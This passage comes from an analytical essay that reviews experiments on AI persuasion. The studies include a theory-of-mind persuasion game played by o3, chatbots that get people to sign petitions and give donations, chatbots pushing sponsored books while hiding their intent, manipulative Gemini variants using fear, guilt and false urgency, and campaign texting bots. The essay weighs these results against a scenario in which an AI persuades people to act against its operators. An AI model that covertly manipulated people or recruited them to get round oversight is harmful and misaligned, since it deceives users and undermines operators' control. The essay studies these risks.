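Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that personalisation has a more basic limit, since it can help only to the extent that people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of all listeners by 9 points and the other half by 7, while an argument about compassion does the reverse. A persuader who knows nothing about a listener moves people by 8 points on average with either argument, while one who always knows which half a listener belongs to moves them by 9. Even perfect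 knowledge of the listener would add only one point, and the partial knowledge gained from a survey would add less.

In earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, new information moved people's political views in the direction it supported, largely regardless of who they were or where they started. Knowing the listener would be much more useful if an argument about compassion, for example, persuaded some people but drove others away. On this account, personal data helps models little because tailoring an argument adds little, so the small effect isn't evidence that they understand people badly. Their success in changing political opinions is also little evidence that they understand people well.

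### Predicting Sally and persuading Anna

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and somebody moves it to a box while she isn't looking. They then ask where Sally will look for it. Language models have answered written versions of this puzzle correctly, but in later tests small changes to the wording made their answers unreliable.

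Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child or a model could reliably give the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally, by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They call this associative theory of mind, a set of learned links between situations and behaviour. Causal theory of mind means understanding that beliefs and wishes produce behaviour, so that changing a person's belief will change what they do.

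The story's reader is also a spectator, who can't influence Sally and doesn't need to find out more about her. Novels are similar, since the narrator often tells the reader what the characters want. Reading them would give a model a lot of practice at following people's motives, but less at noticing when it doesn't know what someone wants.

Ordinary persuasion experiments can't show which kind of theory of mind a model has, because a model can change someone's mind with stock arguments or a lot of statistics. Moore and colleagues therefore designed MindGames, a game in which stock arguments would fail.

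### One game, move by move

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals by text. In one version the proposals concern AI, and each may affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, for nine possible effects in total. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target has its own likes and dislikes and knows only five of the effects.

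In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target initially prefers C. The target wants safer models, faster development and more public trust. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C makes models less safe, or that B speeds up development and increases trust. In the table, each proposal gets one point for every effect the target knows about and likes, minus one for each it knows about and dislikes. The starting scores are invented to fit the rules of the game.

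| What the persuader has told the target | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (on a tie, it keeps its first choice) |
| Also that C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and increases trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by mentioning two particular facts and leaving out two others. If the persuader disclosed everything, the target would choose B, the best proposal for them, and the persuader would lose. The winning message is true but selective, like the shelter's letter that left out the council's sixty new beds.

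In the "revealed" form of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and can win with one message. In the "hidden" form, the persuader can't see either, so it has to ask about both before it can tell which facts to mention.

The target in the first experiment was a bot. GPT-4o labelled each of the persuader's messages according to whether it stated an effect, asked what the target knew or asked what it liked, and a script supplied the reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, accepted every claim as true and always chose the highest-scoring proposal, so flattery, urgency and eloquence had no effect on it.

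Random guessing rarely works in this game. If a persuader states n facts at random from the nine, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never stating either of the two facts that help B. The bracket is the chance that, in that case, both useful facts have been stated. Stating more facts makes both the useful and the harmful ones more likely to come up, so the overall probability peaks at 7.5%, when six facts are stated. Moore and colleagues used a more generous 10% as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5% afterwards.

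### Success without asking

The model was o3, released by OpenAI in April 2025, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The human persuaders came from Prolific. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal in each of the three experiments.

| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | Human persuaders | o3 | Games (human, o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | About 200 each |
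| Bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% | About 200 each |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 44, 43 |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% | 62, 35 |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 57, 23 |
| People with their own views | Revealed | 54% | 94% | 48, 18 |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it persuaded the bot no better than chance, but it did about three times as well as people when it was given that information. People did no better with the information than without it. They probably struggled to work out which two facts would persuade the bot, which o3 did well.

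The hidden game involves more than asking questions. o3 asked 4.7 questions per game on average, not far below the humans' 6.1, but it stated 5.3 facts, compared with the humans' 2.5. Two facts were enough, and stating the wrong ones would lose the game. By the formula above, someone who stated five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, close to o3's win rate.

In an earlier paper on the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), people asked about all of the target's relevant knowledge and wishes in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in that paper, won 78% of revealed games but did not reliably beat chance in hidden ones.

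In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. The researchers assigned them likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards. o3's success in hidden games rose from 6% to 51%. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, though with so few games the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game but, strangely, 2.2 when it could already see the answers.

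People were easier to persuade partly because they were more helpful. They told persuaders what they cared about before anyone asked, with questions such as which option would do most for the environment. They may also have done the persuader a favour when they had nothing to lose. In the second row of the first table, for example, A and C are tied and the bot stays with C, but a person might switch to A because the persuader clearly wants it.

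Moore and colleagues checked what the bot would have done given the same information as the human targets. In hidden games, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was human or o3. So people responded to something other than the strategic choice of facts. Their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's, and were better in 19% of cases, so they weren't simply making mistakes. In the first table, for example, a target who moves from C to A gains by the full facts (from 0 to 1), even though B would have been better still.

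The third experiment let people keep their own views. A survey asked them, for instance, whether they would prefer public trust in language models to increase or decrease, and the persuader saw their answers in revealed games but not in hidden ones. In hidden games, o3 succeeded 43% of the time and human persuaders 37%, a difference that could again be due to chance. In revealed games, o3 succeeded 94% of the time and humans 54%, a statistically significant difference. Persuaders could now also try to change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems.

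Seeing the target's wishes seems to have helped o3 far more here than personal data helped models in the levers study. Most of the difference comes from the game, which Moore and colleagues designed so that a fact that persuades one target could dissuade another. But people discussing shelters or taxes tend to respond to the same facts in similar ways. Personalisation should therefore matter more for choices where the best option varies from person to person, such as pension plans or holidays, than for views on public policy.

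For premise 3, the results mean that o3 used information about a person well when given it and was poor at collecting it from a target that didn't volunteer it, but still persuaded people. Its success against the bot in revealed games is weak evidence of social knowledge, because those games required little more than adding up a list of likes and dislikes. With people, it relied on stating many facts, which also predicts persuasiveness about politics.

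Human persuaders also asked people few questions, about one and a half per game in the second experiment and fewer in the third. If planning theory of mind were essential to persuading people, these persuaders would have used it, since some of them had shown they could by beating the bot in every game they played. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning theory of mind may matter more with listeners who weigh each point carefully, because a stock argument is less likely to satisfy them, but they have not tested this.

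### Doubts about the game

The bot is an unnatural partner because it answers only direct questions. People in conversation normally offer what they think the other person needs, and a model trained on records of such conversations may act as if the bot will too. o3 may therefore have failed because it misread the bot, rather than because it has no concept of other minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge other possibilities, including weak planning over many steps, losing track of who knows what, and errors in the software that labelled the messages. The 6% result shows that o3 failed at the task, but not which ability it lacked. People did much better with the same bot, which suggests that the bot's oddness doesn't fully explain o3's failure.

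The experiments with human targets have a different weakness, because most of their games were excluded from the analysis. The researchers kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. They dropped some because a participant disconnected, but most because the target's first choice didn't fit the wishes the researchers had assigned or inferred. Targets made that choice before they received any message, so persuaders could not affect which games remained. But the rule kept people who had understood the game, or whose survey answers happened to predict their choice, and it left very small groups, such as the 18 games behind the 94% figure. When Moore and colleagues relaxed the rule, o3's improvement from hidden to revealed games in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant, though its lead over humans in the revealed games was significant.

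o3 is also old by the standards of the field, and the 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers already used newer models. Performance in the hidden games did not improve between o1-preview and o3, which came out about seven months apart, but two models from one company are weak evidence about later ones. In principle, a program could play the game well, since it only has to ask two questions, wait for the answers and then mention two facts. If a newer model did this reliably, that would show that the failure was specific to o3 and its generation. The newer model might still be no better at persuading people like those in the second experiment, who told o3 what they wanted without being asked.

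## From changed opinions to signatures, donations and purchases

In most experiments so far, people moved a slider or picked an option in a game. But Premise 4 requires the effect to extend to what people do and to reach many people. Researchers have recently begun to test the part about action directly. Between September 2025 and May 2026, they had chatbots ask people to sign petitions, give away money and choose particular books, and counted how many did.

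### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions that British organisations were running, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants then talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. An active control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

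After agreeing to sign, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a first name, last name and email address, accept email updates from the organisation and press a button. People could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The table shows how much further the persuaded group went than the control group.

| What participants did | September 2025 | March 2026 |
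|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Let the petition's organisation have the charity money, instead of another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | – |

The effects look smaller where participants had to give money or make an effort, though the measures (a share of people, a share of a bonus and a number of clicks) are not strictly comparable. The extra donation averaged 8p, out of bonuses of 50p to £4. The increase in clicks came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and is not statistically significant without it.

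Several changes could explain the seven-point rise in signing between the two experiments. In March the researchers used newer models and new persuasive strategies, and replaced two of the petitions with ones on issues the public ranks as important. The new strategies probably explain only part of the rise, because the instruction to give facts about the issue appeared in both experiments and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16.

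Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The earlier results vary a great deal, however. Another important difference is that street canvassers have to get people to stop and listen, whereas the people who talked to the chatbot were paid to take the survey.

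### The best instruction for opinions was the worst for signatures

In March the researchers compared eight instructions, each given to the model in about 1,000 conversations. They took most of the instructions from research on what gets people to act.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Read descriptions of all the other strategies and use any or none | +23.7 |
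| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how they would act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
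| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 |

Issue information, the fact-heavy approach that worked best on political opinions in the levers study, was also among the best here at increasing support for the petitions, but it produced the fewest signatures. Similarly, in the September experiment, the information instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but its effect on signing was almost the same as theirs (12 points against 13). According to the paper's abstract, all eight strategies outperformed the one that worked best on attitudes, but that strategy is one of the eight, so the number should be seven.

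The researchers found no clear link between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in September (five models and three kinds of conversation) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in March. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

These correlations compare methods, so they don't show whether people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because they rest on only 15 conditions in September and eight strategies in March. By the usual calculation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.55 for September or 0.79 for March. Random error in each measured effect would also pull the correlation towards zero. The evidence is enough to say that a large effect on opinions is a poor guide to the effect on signing, but not that the two are unrelated.

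Participants' reports of how much they learned give clearer evidence of a difference. In September, the conditions in which people reported learning most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no better at getting people to sign (−0.15). The March figures were almost identical, at 0.85 and −0.16. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. Facts had no advantage over the other approaches in getting people to sign, but even the least effective instruction got 16 more people in every hundred to do so, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that information doesn't work.

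### Persuading and mobilising

Suppose the night shelter starts a petition for more beds. Anna has supported shelters for years but has never signed anything, while her neighbour thinks shelters attract crime. A chatbot could use evidence about crime to raise the neighbour's support by ten points, and he might still not care enough to sign. Anna's support can hardly rise, but she may sign as soon as somebody asks her and shows her where.

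Political scientists distinguish persuasion (changing minds) from mobilisation (getting people who already agree to act). When Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants by how much they had supported the petition beforehand, the effects on attitudes appeared mainly among people who had not been supporters, and the effects on behaviour mainly among those who had. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters' ratings were already near the top of the scale and couldn't rise, and concluded that it doesn't explain the split. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the other results well. Facts about an issue give doubters reasons to reconsider, but supporters already have those reasons and need a prompt or a plan to act.

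The petition results support premise 3 more than the opinion results do. Models successfully collected signatures using techniques from the literature on human persuasion, such as asking for a small commitment before a larger one. The "mega" instruction, which let the model choose its technique, worked best, although in the levers study a similar instruction did worse than simply giving information. Models may know better how to ask for an action than how to change a political opinion.

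No technique had much advantage over the others, however. The gap between "mega" and the best single strategy was 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 people in each group. All eight effects were within 7.5 points of each other, whereas the effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. If almost any competent appeal works on people who already sympathise, most of the effect may come from simply asking them. The experiments can't separate the effect of asking from that of the appeal used, because the control group never had a conversation about the petition.

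### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth and final experiment in the expert comparison described earlier tested fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. They chose a charity the firm knew well, Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 per donor. The canvassers had the same pay and prizes as in the contest over opinions.

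Each of 2,888 people talked with Claude, with a canvasser or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, the "impact information" strategy from the petition experiments.

People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more (1.5 to 11.6). One point is a penny, so Claude raised an extra 21p per conversation and the canvassers an extra 7p. The paper's summary describes Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people, which makes the estimate of the canvassers' effect imprecise. The direct difference between Claude and the canvassers, 14.7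 points (11.3 to 18.1), is a better guide.

Claude's lead came mostly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with a canvasser, while the average gift among donors was 12.9 points higher. This pattern resembles mobilisation, since many of the people who gave more with Claude would probably have given something with a canvasser too.

The people being persuaded also rated their partner on 14 statements about how the conversation had affected them, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on every one. Its largest leads were on helping people plan what to do (15.0 points out of 100) and on drawing them into a commitment (12.6), though its instructions had emphasised neither. Hackenburg and colleagues note that someone who feels convinced may give high marks on everything, so the ratings don't show which techniques Claude used. The experiment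 also didn't include an AI restricted to human speed, so it can't show whether Claude's lead over the canvassers again depended on writing more and faster.

### Choosing a sponsored book

Online shopping is a more natural setting for studying persuasion than a conversation about a petition, because shoppers have come to choose something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 American e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Software secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to count as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

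Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied how strongly the site promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favored. The last column shows the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

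| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

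Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share. The result was similar for all five models.

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that warning people and labelling the books would protect them, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Their standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so a modest benefit remains possible. The labelled version also ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Still, more than half of the people who were explicitly warned chose a sponsored book. A label on a product may not help much when the persuasion is in the chatbot's advice. Well-timed warnings might do better, and *Whale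 You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people complied less after a just-in-time warning about manipulation.

The share of people persuaded was 20.5 percentage points lower with the chatbot that hid its intent than with the open one, because the first toned down the techniques that worked. It was still 18 points more effective than the search page, and fewer than 15% of the people who used it reported any bias. A company that cared about complaints as well as sales might well prefer it.

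The researchers also had three other models label the techniques in the conversations. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare. Much more often, the chatbot praised the sponsored book warmly, connected it to the shopper's tastes and wrote about 67 more words about it than about the alternatives, which it described flatly or with caveats. Adding caveats to the other books and underselling them were the two techniques most closely associated with success. This association doesn't prove cause, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. Like the shelter's letter that mentioned the full beds and left out the new ones, such selective descriptions can mislead even when each sentence is defensible.

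The book was free, so choosing one was not a purchase in the usual sense. To measure how much people valued their book, Salvi and colleagues offered to replace it with one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers then revealed which books the site had promoted, the share keeping theirs fell by about five points in the conditions with a persuading chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. It does show that people didn't think less of a book because a chatbot had promoted it. But about two thirds of them preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so most had little at stake in which book they picked. The chatbot changed their choice of book but didn't make them more willing to give up money for it. If about 35% kept their book whether or not it was sponsored,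 about 21% of people with the persuading chatbot would have kept a sponsored book, compared with about 8% of those with the search page.

### Where action did not follow

Other experiments with a wider range of acts had less consistent results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked with the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The experiment therefore compared the effect of a conversation with that of one-sided written material. Afterwards participants could make a commitment that cost no money, or one that cost them part of a bonus.

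| Subject | Commitment that cost no money | Commitment that cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition: more likely after talking with the AI | Donate part of a bonus: no clear difference |
| Investment | Consult a financial adviser: no clear difference | Stake a bonus on the chosen strategy: more likely after talking with the AI |
| Food supplements | Consult a health adviser: no clear difference | Give up part of a bonus for a trial: no clear difference |

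The AI changed some beliefs in all three subject areas, but these changes did not reliably lead to action. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. The organisations, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed they were real when they made their decisions.

One group of participants talked with a version of the model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Another group talked with a version that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the other's. Both versions did about equally well at changing beliefs about policy and collecting petition signatures, which fits the finding that the choice of technique made little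 difference to signing.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) also found a gap between opinions and decisions, in a smaller experiment with 407 people. An assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. Some features of its conversation changed how persuasive it was, but they had no detectable effect on whether people relied on the assistant. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect.

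### Ten months later

Most experiments measure persuasion within minutes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the expert comparison. Of those who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 rated the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation.

Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after talking to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI remained ahead by only 1.5 points, with about 14% of its original effect left. In the levers study, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the change seems to disappear within the first few months.

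About four and a half months after their conversation, the donors received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations. The difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 originally.

These results are evidence against one sceptical explanation, that people only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If they had, the difference between the AI and the human persuaders should not have lasted ten months. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, but people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human.

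The fading of persuasion matters less for acts than for opinions, because a signature stays on the petition and a donation stays with the charity after the person has forgotten the reason for it. A persuader who reaches people just before they decide doesn't need a lasting effect. Each petition signer also agreed to receive the organisation's emails, which gave the organisation a small amount of power in the sense used here, because it can ask them again. But the persuasion didn't make people detectably more willing to give a second time, so a persuader who needed continuing help would have to keep persuading them. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or weaken it.

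### Cheap acts and costly ones

For Hinton's argument about levers to hold, people would have to do things that a machine can't do itself and that its operators would try to prevent. An engineer who leaves a system running against orders risks her job, and somebody who forces his way into a government building risks prison. They would probably have to keep cooperating for days or weeks, during which they could change their minds or colleagues could object. In these experiments, participants took minutes to give an email address, donate part of a £1 bonus they had just received, or choose among free books, and most people could see these acts as harmless or good.

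Experiments won't close this gap, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for using small stakes. The best evidence on higher-stakes acts therefore comes from businesses, and one large study found humans more persuasive than AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined calls that a Chinese consumer-finance company made, mostly in 2021 and 2022, to people who were overdue on loan payments by about 160 dollars on average.

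The company randomly assigned some borrowers to receive calls from either an AI or a human during the first days after a missed payment. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. Humans then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the following 11 months. Borrowers first called by the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months.

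In the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke with the AI were already 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who spoke with a human caller, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise made to a machine may not feel binding, and that people may be less ashamed to default when dealing with one.

The company's AI was far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. It sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, replied from scripts and spoke in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well a current language model would collect debts. The explanation about promises is more relevant, because better arguments might not solve that problem. But it would apply only where people know they are dealing with a machine, and nobody told the Save the Children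 donors whether their partner was one. In an earlier experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, AI callers sold a loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. That experiment also used an older system, and the renewal was an attractive offer.

The first half of premise 4 is therefore well supported for small acts soon after a conversation, especially among people who already sympathise. For acts that demand a lot of people, the evidence is thin and mostly about obsolete technology. The results on mobilisation suggest that the persuader in Hinton's scenario might not need to convert a typical engineer if it could find one who already doubted her orders and only needed encouragement. Such people are presumably rare, so the chance of finding one depends on how many people the persuader can talk to.

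## From one conversation to influence over many people

A persuader looking for one engineer with doubts would do best to talk to everybody, and for a language model talking is cheap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put the computing cost of a short political conversation at about five cents. But most people ignore most political messages, opinions drift back within months, and the other side is usually talking too. Whether an effect measured in one conversation adds up to influence over a public depends on five factors, which multiply:

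people won over = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts × share that rivals leave in place

If any factor is close to zero, so is the result. Most experiments measure the third factor and sometimes the fourth, because they pay participants to engage. Chen and colleagues also tried to measure the second, starting from the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it.

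### The price of a conversation

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a persuasive one, or chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the persuasive video, a teacher explained why he wanted state colleges to charge illegal immigrants the lower fees that residents pay. The chatbot argued for the same policy. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Both models are older than the ones that beat the debaters in 2026.

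The researchers then tried to recruit people to chat outside a paid survey. Adverts on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second set of adverts offered $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw them (0.9%) typed at least two messages. At the same rates, showing the second set to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or about 0.04% of the people reached. The researchers speak of votes, but they had measured support for a policy.

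Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot wins someone over for between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for YouTube adverts. This comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer from 12 experts was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, and assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At 14%, an advert would win someone over for about $7, making the chatbot much more expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two unequally. A chatbot may well lose less of its effect than an advert does, since someone typing replies must be paying some attention. But the chatbot's effect would shrink too, because the survey participants were more receptive than the people recruited through Meta.

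### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of American campaigns are experimenting with chatbots that talk to voters. In an early trial in 2023, a bot called Ashley phoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. Swenson (2023) reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley answered questions about the candidate accurately in a test but gave false information once the conversation went off topic. For the 2026 midterm elections, several vendors sell AI conversations by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

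The most useful engagement figure comes from a campaign rather than a vendor. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and that about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with his chatbot.

Vendors' own claims are harder to interpret. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it has sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. Some of the difference might be replies asking the firm to stop texting. He also told KERA News that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, and told CBS News that the same share stay for at least an hour.

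These chatbots may also be less persuasive than the ones in experiments. Santalucia says Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, a technique that puts listening first. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested that technique, it did worse than simply instructing the AI to persuade. Vector has a second bot check each reply, which delays responses, and Convos, another vendor, restricts its agent to material the campaign supplies. Both precautions make sense for a campaign that fears embarrassment, but they limit speed and the supply of facts, which seem to have given AI most of its lead over human experts.

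A campaign can't tell from the number of conversations whether anybody changed their vote. To find out, it would have to leave a randomly chosen group of voters alone and compare them with the rest.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments closer to a real election, published in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 citizens rated their support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talked with a chatbot that promoted one of them. The conversations had a median length of about six minutes, according to CBS News, and three rounds of messages, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary in the same journal, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Lin and Czarnek's team had told the model to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments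 to each participant's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

| Who talked with the chatbot | Shift towards its side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| US participants, overall | About 2 to 3 |
| Trump supporters, with a pro-Harris chatbot discussing policy | 3.9 |
| Harris supporters, with a pro-Trump chatbot discussing policy | 2.3 |
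| Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland | Up to 10 |
| Massachusetts voters, on psychedelic drugs | More than 10 |

The American effect is larger than the average effect of a political advert, according to Vargiu and Nai, and about a third of it remained a month later. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect". By 2024 most Americans had known about Trump and Harris for years, but probably few had a settled view on psychedelics, which would explain why opinions on the ballot measure moved so much further.

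Rand also said that roughly one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes him cautioning that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". The setting was also artificial. Participants had agreed to talk to the AI and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign can ignore a chatbot and hear many opposing messages.

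The American results give a rough idea of how much those opposing messages might cancel. Suppose half the voters support Trump and half support Harris, and each campaign's chatbot talks with everyone on the other side. The pro-Harris chatbot would move the whole electorate by 3.9 / 2 = 1.95 points on average, and the pro-Trump chatbot would move it back by 2.3 / 2 = 1.15 points. That leaves a net shift of 0.8 points toward Harris, so the pro-Trump chatbot would cancel about 59% of the pro-Harris chatbot's effect. This is only a starting point, because no participant heard from both chatbots, and someone who did might discount both.

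### Texting a million voters

Suppose a campaign sends a text about one policy to a million voters, and a chatbot talks with everyone who engages. The calculation below takes four assumptions from the evidence:

- **Effect per conversation.** Support rises by 13 percentage points, as Chen and colleagues measured. This is a share of people, so it converts directly into a number of supporters, which an average movement on a rating scale does not.
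- **Share that lasts.** After five weeks 5 of the 13 points remain, or 38%.
- **Rivals.** They cancel 60% of what remains, the rounded result of the American example.
- **Engagement.** It varies from the rate for Meta adverts to the 100% that experiments pay for.

| Share who engage | Basis | Conversations | Won over at first | Left after five weeks | Left after rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
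| 0.9% | Paid Meta adverts | 9,000 | 1,170 | 450 | 180 |
| 1.7% | Parsi's texts | 17,000 | 2,210 | 850 | 340 |
| 10% | Top of the response rate Vector claims | 100,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | Everyone engages, as in an experiment | 1,000,000 | 130,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

At the rate Parsi's campaign achieved, it would gain 340 supporters from a million texts, or 0.03% of the people it texted. A gain that small could decide only a very close contest.

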